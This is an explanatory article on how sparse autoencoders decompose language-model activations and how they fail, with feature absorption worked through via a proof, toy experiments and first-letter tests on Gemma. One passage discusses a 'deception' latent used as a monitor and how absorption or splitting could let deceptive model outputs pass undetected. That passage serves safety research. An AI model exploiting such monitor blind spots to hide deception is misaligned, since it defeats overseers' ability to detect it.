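# Absorption, splitting and merged concepts: how sparse dictionaries of neural network features fail

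## What a sparse dictionary is meant to recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts from a dictionary of thousands or even millions. Researchers hope that each part stands for one concept a person could name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations. Researchers use these dictionaries to trace how a model reaches an answer, and some hope to use them to catch dangerous behaviour. The dictionaries also fail in a few recurring ways, most of which result from how people train them.

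### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model works on a long list of numbers called the activation vector. The layers contain neurons, each of which outputs a single number. The simplest hope for interpretability was that each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing.

Some do. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found neurons in the middle layers that seem devoted to a single context, such as Python code. In the early layers they found many neurons that each fire on a large collection of unrelated word sequences. The field calls such neurons polysemantic. Anyone who sees one fire cannot tell which of its triggers is present. (Recent work argues that neurons are more readable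 than this history suggests, which matters mostly for tracing circuits.)

The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept the model itself represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the geometry that makes this possible. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore give each of a very large number of features its own direction. This causes interference, in which an active feature makes every feature whose direction overlaps with its own look slightly active too.

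Features that are stored in the same dimension seldom interfere with each other if each one is rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single number *h* stores two unrelated features, "dog" and "tax". "Dog" adds 1 to *h* and "tax" subtracts 1, so a positive *h* means dog and a negative *h* means tax. The only mistakes come when both are present, because they cancel to zero and look like neither. If each feature independently appears on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand. The readout has to be nonlinear, because the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the two are.

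Trained networks learn such arrangements, at least small ones. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as opposite pairs, as in the dog and tax example, and at 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

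That large language models do the same is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable parts even where there is no superposition. An interpretable dictionary is therefore not proof of the superposition hypothesis that motivated it.

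SAEs also depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features correspond to directions and that an activation vector *x* is roughly a weighted sum of them:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction of feature *j* and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature is present. For an SAE to work, nearly all the $a_j$ must be zero on any one input. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept, and there is good evidence against it. Some models, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

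### The autoencoder and its loss

If activations really are sparse sums of directions, the task is to work backwards from many activations to the directions. An SAE does this with two maps. The encoder takes the activation and decides which parts are present and how strongly, and the decoder adds those parts back together:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

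Each entry $f_i$ belongs to one latent, the unit of the learned dictionary. The nonlinearity σ sets most entries to zero, and a latent "fires" when its entry is above zero. When it fires, it adds its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction in activation space, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, scaled by $f_i$. The number of latents is the dictionary's width, and it usually far exceeds the number of dimensions in *x*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. The average number of latents that fire on one input is the L0, so a low L0 means high sparsity.

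Training adjusts both maps to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. *S* penalises activity in the latents, with λ setting how heavily, and some designs add an auxiliary term to keep latents from falling out of use. Four designs account for most of the SAEs in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

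- An L1 SAE penalises the sum of all the latents' activations.
- A TopK SAE has no penalty and simply keeps the *k* largest activations on each input, setting the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so that *k* is only an average and a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
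- A JumpReLU SAE, the design of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, below which the latent stays at zero, and penalises the number of latents that fire.

The L1 penalty came first. It penalizes the strength of an activation as well as its presence, so it pushes every activation below its proper value, a bias known as shrinkage. An SAE could also halve the penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving its activations and doubling the length of its decoder columns. Trainers usually prevent this by holding the decoder columns at length one. Later designs mostly avoid shrinkage, but they still penalize or cap firing.

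### Latents as detectors

Many papers use "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the dictionary learned. Shi and colleagues use separate terms, which is useful because an analyst has to establish whether a latent the dictionary learned matches a feature of the model. The encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it writes, so a latent may write exactly the "dog" direction yet fire on only some dogs.

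One way to check is to treat the latent as a detector and count its mistakes. Suppose 100 passages out of 1,000 are about dogs, and a latent labelled "dog" fires on 75 passages, of which 72 are about dogs. Its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 72/75 or 0.96. Its recall, the share of the dog passages that it catches, is 72/100 or 0.72. The F1 score combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

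and comes to 0.82 here. Gurnee and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for reading the pair. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit tracks something narrower than its label, while the reverse suggests something broader, or a jumble.

The standard comparison for such a score is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. The probe can use every dimension of the activation, so its score gives a fair idea of how much information about dogs can be found there. But the probe is limited by its labelled data. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians, which may learn to detect people in general if the other examples are random words. A good probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

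A *k*-sparse probe uses only the *k* most useful neurons or latents. In the dog example, suppose that a second latent fires on 20 of the 28 dog passages that the "dog" latent missed, and on nothing else. A probe with *k* = 2 that answers "dog" when either latent fires catches 92 of the 100 dog passages, still with three false alarms, and F1 rises from 0.82 to 0.94. The dictionary therefore contained information about dogs that the "dog" latent alone missed.

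### What the loss rewards

The loss combines the distance between an activation vector and its reconstruction with a penalty on feature activity. Training therefore selects for a dictionary that reduces the distance with little activity, and neither term depends on whether the features correspond to dogs or any other concept.

On a passage about a poodle, a model might represent three features, "animal", "dog" and "poodle", with perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each. A faithful dictionary fires three latents, one for each feature. Another dictionary could have a "poodle" latent that writes the sum of all three directions, and leave its "animal" and "dog" latents silent. Its reconstruction is identical, but only one latent fires. Under an L1 penalty with decoder columns of length one, the penalty drops from 3 to √3, about 1.73. Under TopK, two slots are freed, which the SAE can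 use to reduce error elsewhere. The training objective therefore favors the second dictionary because the faithful one uses a separate latent for each feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for two features in *A is for Absorption*.

Taken to its limit, the same preference leads to an absurd result: a dictionary that is as sparse as possible but contains no structure. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space.

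The combined loss can be lower for an oversized dictionary even at modest sizes, not only in the limit. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data made of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the right number of latents was two by construction. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalty weights.

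The objective can recover the true features when they are independent. Chanin and colleagues built a toy model with four features that fired independently of each other, and an SAE with four latents recovered all four exactly. Problems appeared when they made one feature fire only when another did. In this relation, called a hierarchy, a child feature such as "poodle" is present only when its parent, "dog", is present. Hierarchies are very common among human concepts.

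A larger artificial test suggests the same. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with hierarchy and correlation built in and the linear representation hypothesis true by construction. None of the five SAE designs they trained performed perfectly. The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, as the benchmark recommends, so they could not cover every feature, which may explain some of the shortfall. It does not explain the most telling result, which is that Matching Pursuit, a design that picks its latents one after another, improved its reconstruction by exploiting overlaps between feature directions without learning the features themselves.

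*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, even if the linear representation hypothesis holds, the training problem is underdetermined. It also proves that the problem has many spurious solutions, and training can settle on one whose latents mix concepts. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found the model's features.

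### The ways a dictionary fails

The failures have names, and one family of concepts is enough to illustrate them all.

- Absorption: the "dog" latent fires on terriers and spaniels but stays silent on poodles, because the "poodle" latent already writes the dog direction.
- Splitting: a small dictionary has one "dog" latent, and a larger one has separate latents for poodles, terriers and spaniels in its place.
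- Hedging: a dictionary with too few latents to go round mixes part of the "dog" direction into its "animal" latent, because the two features so often occur together.
- Conflation: "animal", "dog" and "poodle" share a single latent, so that its firing does not settle which of them is present; hedging is one route to this more general condition.
- Composition: one latent stands for "black poodle", although colour and breed vary independently and the model represents them separately.
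- Dead latents: some latents never fire on the evaluation data, for dogs or for anything else.

Some of these failures are worse than others. Separate latents for poodles and terriers may be what an analyst wants, and a dead latent wastes computing power without misleading anyone. Absorption can mislead, because the "dog" latent looks right on every passage where it fires.

A reviewer at an AI company might have to decide whether to approve a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a certain latent fires in the company's model. Her colleagues labelled the latent "deception" after reading the 20 passages on which it fired most strongly, all of which involved somebody lying. Those passages are evidence about the latent's precision, but only for its strongest firings. She has most reason to fear a failure of recall, in which the model deceives someone and the latent stays at zero.

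Each failure would give the reviewer a different problem. If deception has split, the latent may cover lies about money and miss lies about test results. If deception shares a latent with fiction or role-play, she will get alarms over short stories. With absorption, a narrower latent fires instead on certain deceptions, and the passages her colleagues read would look just as convincing. Chanin and colleagues single out deceptive behaviour as a case where this matters, since a monitor needs latents that track the behaviour fully. The reviewer needs to collect deceptive transcripts without using the latent, then count how many it misses.

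## Why a general latent falls silent on specific cases

Absorption can make a "deception" latent miss some deceptions even when training has gone well. The loss is lower with the gap than without it, so more data would not fix the problem. Even a perfectly trained SAE can have a "dog" latent that doesn't activate on poodles. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in the case of two features, and traced an example of it inside a working language model.

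### The proof for two features

In a simple example, a parent feature, "dog", has direction $v_1$, and a child feature, "poodle", has direction $v_2$. The directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Each feature has strength 1 when it is present, and "poodle" is never present without "dog". The activation vector is $v_1 + v_2$ for a poodle, with probability $p_{11}$; $v_1$ for any other dog, with probability $p_{10}$; and zero when there is no dog.

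The SAE has two latents and no biases. Its nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each latent has an encoder row $e$ and a decoder column $d$. The proof compares a family of such SAEs, indexed by a number δ between 0 and 1:

$$e_1 = v_1 - \delta v_2, \qquad d_1 = v_1$$

$$e_2 = v_2, \qquad d_2 = v_2 + \delta v_1$$

At δ = 0 this is the faithful dictionary, with one latent for each feature. As δ grows, the "poodle" latent writes more of the "dog" direction, and the "dog" latent's encoder subtracts more of any "poodle" in the input.

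On a dog that is not a poodle, the first latent fires at 1 and the second stays at zero, so the output is $v_1$, as it should be. On a poodle, the first latent fires at $(v_1 - \delta v_2)\cdot(v_1 + v_2) = 1 - \delta$ and the second fires at 1. The output is

$$(1-\delta)\,v_1 + (v_2 + \delta v_1) = v_1 + v_2$$

which is again exactly right. Whatever part of the "dog" direction the first latent stops writing, the second latent supplies. The reconstruction error is zero for every δ, and the members of the family differ only in their sparsity penalty.

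Under an L1 penalty, a poodle costs $(1-\delta) + 1 = 2 - \delta$ and any other dog costs 1, so the expected cost is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This cost falls steadily as δ rises, at the rate $p_{11}$. Since nothing offsets this fall, any positive penalty weight favours full absorption, provided that poodles sometimes occur. Suppose 25% of inputs contain a dog and 5% contain a poodle, the rates Chanin and colleagues used in their toy model. Then $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, and the cost falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1.

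These figures slightly overstate the advantage of absorption, because the second decoder column grows to length √2, while training usually holds the columns at length one. Under that constraint, the "poodle" latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to make up for its shorter column. The sparsity penalty becomes $p_{11}(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}) + p_{10}$, which still falls as δ rises to 1, but ends at 0.27 instead of 0.25.

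At δ = 1, the latent an analyst would label "dog" fires only on dogs other than poodles. It has no false positives, and at the toy model's rates it catches 80% of dogs. Its decoder column is still exactly the true "dog" direction, so an analyst who checked only the direction would find nothing wrong. The "poodle" latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but its decoder column includes the "dog" direction as well as the "poodle" direction.

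The saving equals $p_{11}$ (or about 0.59 of it with columns of length one), so it is larger for common children than for rare ones. It also requires a latent for the child. The gaps in a general latent are therefore likely to fall on cases common enough to have their own latents, which an analyst would not expect the general latent to miss.

### When the cost counts active latents

The argument changes for JumpReLU SAEs, whose penalty is the number of active latents. For every δ below 1, the "dog" latent still fires on poodles, however weakly, so the penalty on a poodle is 2 and the expected penalty stays at 0.30. It drops to 0.25 only when δ reaches 1.

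Full absorption still gives the lowest loss, but a little absorption doesn't reduce the loss at all, and a pure count has no slope for training to follow. Both obstacles are smaller in actual JumpReLU training. The "dog" latent turns off as soon as its activation drops below its threshold, which happens before δ reaches 1 and adds a small reconstruction error. Training also uses a smoothed version of the count's abrupt step, which provides a slope near the threshold.

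TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no penalty to save on, so all they gain from absorption is the freed slots mentioned earlier.

### What training finds

The proof compares SAEs constructed by hand, so it doesn't show whether training would find the absorbing one. To test this in a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues generated 50-dimensional activations from four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. They then trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four, as described earlier.

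The researchers then made the second feature appear only when the first did, while keeping it on 5% of inputs. The new SAE learned the δ = 1 solution. The first latent kept a perfect decoder direction but fired only when the first feature was present without the second, and the second latent's decoder direction was the sum of both feature directions. The SAE recovered the other two features, which were still independent, as cleanly as before.

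This is good evidence about the cause, because the number of features and how often each one appeared were the same in both runs. A shortage of latents cannot explain the result, since the SAE had one for every feature. The absorbing solution also depends on a mismatch between encoder and decoder, so an SAE that must use the same weights for both cannot learn it in this form. One proposed remedy is based on this idea.

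A second experiment used a BatchTopK SAE with an average of *k* = 2 active latents per input and 12 perpendicular features. The parent appeared on 40% of inputs, the child appeared on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features appeared independently on 15% of inputs. The SAE again showed clear absorption between parent and child, even though it had no L1 penalty.

However, the SAE in that experiment could use slightly fewer latents per input than a faithful dictionary would have needed. On average, 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features were present per input, and a faithful dictionary needs one latent for each, while an absorbing dictionary needs only 1.90 on average. The result shows that absorption does not depend on an L1 penalty, but it provides little evidence about how much a BatchTopK SAE absorbs when *k* is well above 2.14.

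### Partial absorption

In the experiments so far, every feature had a strength of exactly 1 whenever it was present. Real features probably vary in strength, but an absorbing latent writes them in a fixed proportion. A "poodle" latent that writes both "dog" and "poodle" this way cannot represent a passage where "dog" is unusually weak.

Chanin and colleagues tested this by giving the parent's strength a variance of 0.1. In a separate run, they kept the strengths fixed but loosened the hierarchy by letting the child appear without its parent 5% of the time. The table shows sample activations from both runs.

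| Run | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
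| Child sometimes alone | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

The first run shows what Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. When both features are present at full strength, the parent latent still fires, but at less than a quarter of its usual level, and it stops firing once the parent feature becomes weak enough.

The numbers make sense if the child latent's decoder column has length one. To write one unit of the child while firing at 1.27, the child latent must also write about $\sqrt{1.27^2 - 1} \approx 0.78$ units of the parent. The parent latent then adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75 the child latent already writes slightly too much, and the parent latent cannot correct this because latents can only add. This is also why the SAE stops short of full absorption. A child latent that always wrote a whole unit of the parent would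 overshoot whenever the parent was weaker than that.

Partial absorption can be as bad for a monitor as full absorption. In the first run, an alarm that required half the parent latent's usual activation would miss all three inputs where the child was present.

In the second run, absorption causes an error when the child appears without the parent, because the child latent still adds some of the parent to the reconstruction. By the same arithmetic, it adds about 0.32 units of the parent when both are present and about 0.29 when the child is alone, where it should add none. The weight of the penalty now matters because it determines how much of this error is worth accepting. Absorption was much weaker than in the first run, with the parent latent at two thirds of its usual level, but it still occurred, so a hierarchy with occasional exceptions is enough to cause it.

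### The magnitude condition

By setting every strength to 1, the proof also hides a condition. Let the parent have strength $a_1$ and the child $a_2$. On an input with both, the parent latent would have to fire at $a_1 - \delta a_2$ for the reconstruction to stay exact, and a latent cannot fire below zero. Exact reconstruction therefore requires

$$a_1 \ge \delta\, a_2$$

on every input where the two occur together. If "dog" has strength 0.3 and "poodle" has strength 0.9 on some passage, δ can be at most one third. For the parent latent to be completely silent on poodles with no error at all, $a_1$ would have to equal $\delta a_2$ every time, so the two strengths would have to keep a constant ratio.

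Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use this point in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* to argue that absorption is not inevitable. They allow the child to be stronger than the parent by any factor, which rules out an exact absorbing solution for every δ above zero. That leaves the opposite exchange, in which the parent latent fires more strongly and the child latent writes its own direction minus some of the parent's. The latents work just as well as detectors after this exchange, because each still fires on exactly the same inputs. This argument is part of their case that a large enough dictionary recovers parents and children together.

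Peng and colleagues' argument does not carry over to an SAE with an L1 penalty. They judge a dictionary by its reconstruction alone and let it use as many latents per input as there are features present, so firing fewer has no benefit. Under an L1 penalty, a small amount of absorption lowers the penalty by an amount proportional to δ. The error it causes on any input is at most $(\delta a_2)^2$, which is far smaller than that reduction when δ is small. Some absorption therefore still lowers the total loss, whatever the strengths, and the magnitude condition limits how far it goes. The condition matters more for designs that count active latents, because the count does not fall until the parent latent is fully silent.

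### Beyond one family of solutions

Shi and colleagues list other limits of the proof. It covers one family of SAEs, with perpendicular features and no biases, and shows that the absorbing SAE has the lowest loss in that family. An SAE outside the family could in principle have a lower loss without absorbing.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that a dictionary's latents must satisfy at a local minimum of the loss, where no small change can lower it. The setting is idealized in that there is no encoder, so the activations can take whatever non-negative values minimize the loss on each input. The L1 penalty and the decoder columns of length one are the usual ones. One consequence of the conditions is that an optimal dictionary has no latent that turns on only while another is active, as a faithful "poodle" latent would.

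For two latents, the condition is that −cos θ lies within the range of values the "poodle" latent takes when the "dog" latent is off. Here θ is the angle between the two decoder columns, and the values are measured after subtracting the "poodle" latent's average and rescaling so that its lowest value is −1. In the faithful dictionary, the "poodle" latent is always off when the "dog" latent is off, so the range is the single point −1. The condition then holds only if cos θ = 1, which would mean that both latents have the same decoder direction.

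Absorption removes the conflict. The two latents now never fire together, so the "poodle" latent is sometimes on while the "dog" latent is off. At the toy model's rates, the range runs from −1 to 19, which includes −0.71, the value for columns along $v_1$ and $v_1 + v_2$. The partially absorbed dictionary in the table also avoids the conflict, because its child latent is sometimes on while its parent latent is off.

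This result is stronger than the original proof because it shows that the faithful dictionary is not even a local minimum, while the original proof only compared it with one alternative. It also seems relevant to real SAEs. Dorrell found that they satisfy the conditions on their training data, though less and less on data further from it.

Training might also get stuck in absorption even when a better solution exists. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that hierarchies produce absorbing solutions that are partial minima of the reconstruction error. At such a point, adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error. Unlike Dorrell's analysis, this result covers designs without an L1 penalty.

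A reader who looks further will find the word "absorption" used for something else. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to a parent and its children that collapse into one shared direction, which is conflation in the terms used here. They derive when this is cheaper under a penalty λ on each active latent. With *k* children active, each differing from the shared direction by an amount α, one shared latent beats *k* separate ones once

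$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The formula matches a simple count, in which one latent gives a penalty of λ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, and *k* latents give a penalty of $k\lambda$ with no error. This kind of merging therefore requires a penalty above a threshold, whereas any L1 penalty is enough to cause absorption in a strict hierarchy.

### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

The evidence from a real model comes from a spelling task that Chanin and colleagues gave to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs for that model. Each prompt contained a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new word whose first letter the model had to give. Spelling is a convenient test because the correct label for every word is known and the model is good at the task.

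One of these SAEs, at layer 3, has about 16,000 latents, of which 59 fire on an average token. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In one sample prompt it fired on every S word except "short". The model could give the first letter of "short", and a linear probe trained to recognize words starting with S classified it correctly, so the information was present in the activation. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" and little else, fired instead of latent 6510.

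If this is absorption, latent 1085 should contribute the "starts with S" direction. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The decoder column of latent 1085 has a similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, so someone searching the dictionary for "starts with S" latents could easily miss it. But on "short" it fires at about five times the activation of latent 6510, so it contributes a similar amount of the direction.

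A shared direction does not prove that the model uses it, so the researchers ran two ablations, experiments that remove a component and measure how the output changes. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back into the activation so that inserting the SAE would not itself change the model's answer.

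The first ablation set each active latent to zero in turn on the token "short". Removing latent 1085 lowered the measure by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. In this dictionary, the model's information that "short" starts with S therefore depends almost entirely on latent 1085, which nobody would have labelled as a spelling latent.

Latent 1085 presumably carries other information about the word "short", and removing that information might also have caused the drop. In the second ablation, the researchers therefore removed everything latent 1085 writes except the component along the probe's direction. The drop disappeared, so it had come from removing the "starts with S" component.

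Together the two tests are convincing for this word, because they show that the other latent contains the missing direction and that the model's answer depends on that direction. But as Shi and colleagues point out, this is one latent in one dictionary. An F1 of 0.81 also implies many other mistakes, and the example of "short" alone cannot show how many of them have the same cause, although Chanin and colleagues later found some absorption in every SAE they tested.

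## How to measure absorption in a trained dictionary

To find out how often latents fail the way the "starts with S" latent fails on "short", Chanin and colleagues turned their ablation test into a count that they could repeat for every letter in hundreds of SAEs. They looked for words whose first letter a probe can read from the activation even though the dictionary's latents for that letter don't fire. They then checked whether another latent supplied the first-letter information instead.

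### The first-letter procedure

The test words are single tokens made of English letters, and each prompt asks the model for the first letter of one of them. The researchers trained their probes on 80% of the words and used the rest for testing. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the word's token.
2. Find the letter's main latents with a *k*-sparse probe. Start with the best single latent, and add another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
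3. Collect the test words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is at zero. If a letter has more than 200 of these, take a random 200.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter falls when each active latent goes to zero.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

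The absorption rate for the letter is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Step 2 keeps harmless splits out of the count. In one layer 0 dictionary, one latent fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Both are main latents, so a capitalised word that activates only the second does not count as a miss. Step 3 relies on the probe because a dictionary can hardly recover a letter that is not readable from the activation.

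Chanin and colleagues chose the three thresholds by inspecting examples, but the exact values seem to matter little. Real splits typically raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.10, while other additions raised it by less than 0.01. Most absorbing latents had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, well above the cutoff. The researchers expected any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 to work equally well for the gap between the two largest effects.

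As an invented example, suppose 1,000 test words start with S and the probe classifies 900 of them correctly. The best latent has an F1 of 0.78. Adding a second raises it to 0.84, and adding a third raises it only to 0.845, so S has two main latents. At least one of them fires on 720 of the 900 words, which leaves 180 misses. On 130 of these, one latent's effect is at least 1.0 larger than any other's. For four of those 130 words, that latent's cosine similarity with the probe is below 0.025, so they don't count as absorption. The other 126 do, so the absorption rate is 126/900, or 14%.

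The main latents miss 20% of the words in this example, and absorption explains 14 percentage points of that. The other 6 points, or 54 misses, remain unexplained. The absorption rate does not include them, so recall is worth reporting too.

### Rates in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Chanin and colleagues tested all the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents that were trained on Gemma-2-2B's main activation vector. None of these SAEs had first-letter latents that matched the linear probe. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also depended on the letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

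The letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The latents that look cleanest on the passages where they fire therefore tend to miss the most passages where they should fire.

The absorption rate rose with both width and sparsity. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35, so absorption alone hid more than a third of the words that the probe could classify. The proof in the previous section suggests why. A wider dictionary has more latents for specific words that could absorb a letter, and a lower L0 puts more pressure on the dictionary to fire one latent instead of two. Rates differed widely between letters but had no clear pattern across layers.

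The Gemma Scope SAEs all use the JumpReLU design. To see whether absorption occurs elsewhere, the researchers trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on Llama. They found absorption in these SAEs too, so it is clearly not limited to one model or one way of enforcing sparsity. There were too few SAEs to rank the designs.

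### Why the rate is an underestimate

The procedure requires one dominant absorbing latent. If two latents supply the S of a word in equal shares, neither leads by 1.0 and the word doesn't count. It also requires the main latents to be completely inactive, so it misses partial absorption. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe their rate as a conservative baseline. The procedure may also count words that aren't cases of absorption, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated how often this happens.

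The procedure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's token to the last token of the prompt, where it produces its answer. Ablating a latent at the word's token after that has almost no effect on the answer, so the measured rate would be close to zero even if absorption were common. Chanin and colleagues reported rates only for layers 0 to 17, though they believe absorption continues in later layers.

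### SAEBench's version

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. It measures how much of the letter's direction each latent writes. If latent *i* fires at $f_i$, its decoder column is $d_i$ and the probe's direction is $p$, both of length one, then its contribution is

$$c_i = f_i \,(d_i \cdot p)$$

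A word can count as absorbed when the probe classifies it correctly and the main latents together contribute less than $x \cdot p$, the amount of the letter's direction in the activation itself. Its score is the share of the dictionary's contribution that comes from absorbing latents:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}$$

All other words that the probe classifies correctly score zero, and the average over all of them is the dictionary's score.

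This version detects partial absorption. In the toy experiment with varying strengths, the parent latent contributed 0.22 units of the parent's direction on one input and the child latent contributed the other 0.78. The score for that input is 0.78, whereas the original procedure would have skipped it because the parent latent was still firing. This version also adds up the contributions of several absorbing latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that in some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved weakly firing main latents, several absorbing latents, or both.

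However, the score can count accidental overlap as absorption. The published settings have no minimum cosine similarity or contribution and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so any latent outside the main set counts if it writes a positive amount of the letter's direction. The score also cannot show that the model uses what those latents write, which the ablation was meant to test. SAEBench's charts show one minus the score, so higher values on them are better.

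Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption fell as L0 rose and worsened with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It also worsened with width in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents.

SAEBench's software also reports a full absorption rate, which *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes as the share of words that show extreme absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar, stricter test to 36 Gemma SAEs. It counted a word as absorbed only if no main latent fired and another latent accounted for at least 40% of the letter's direction in the activation, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, the average rate was 22% to 32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. In TopK SAEs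 with an L0 of 160 or more, it never exceeded 2.4%.

Those rates weight every letter equally, but the absorption figures below pool all the words, so common letters count for more. Precision and F1 are for each letter's first main latent.

| SAE | L0 | Words absorbed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
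| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The fourth row shows why absorption rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a dictionary. That SAE has no absorption because its latents fire on almost everything. On average, a letter's main latent fires on at least half the words starting with each of about nine different letters.

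A low absorption rate can also mean that there is no general latent to absorb from. The ReLU SAEs, which use the L1 penalty, never exceeded an average rate of 7.8%. But in those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, and no other latent covered the words they missed. This may explain why the result seems to contradict SAEBench, where ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption of any design. SAEBench's looser score counts small contributions from many latents, which the stricter test ignores.

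In the TopK SAEs with *k* = 20, the main latent's value before the cutoff was still positive on 85% to 96% of the words where only a more specific latent fired, so the encoder usually detected the letter. At *k* = 80 and above, the main latent's median rank on these words was between 500 and 2,900, so allowing a few more active latents would not have made it fire.

### Can spelling stand in for deception?

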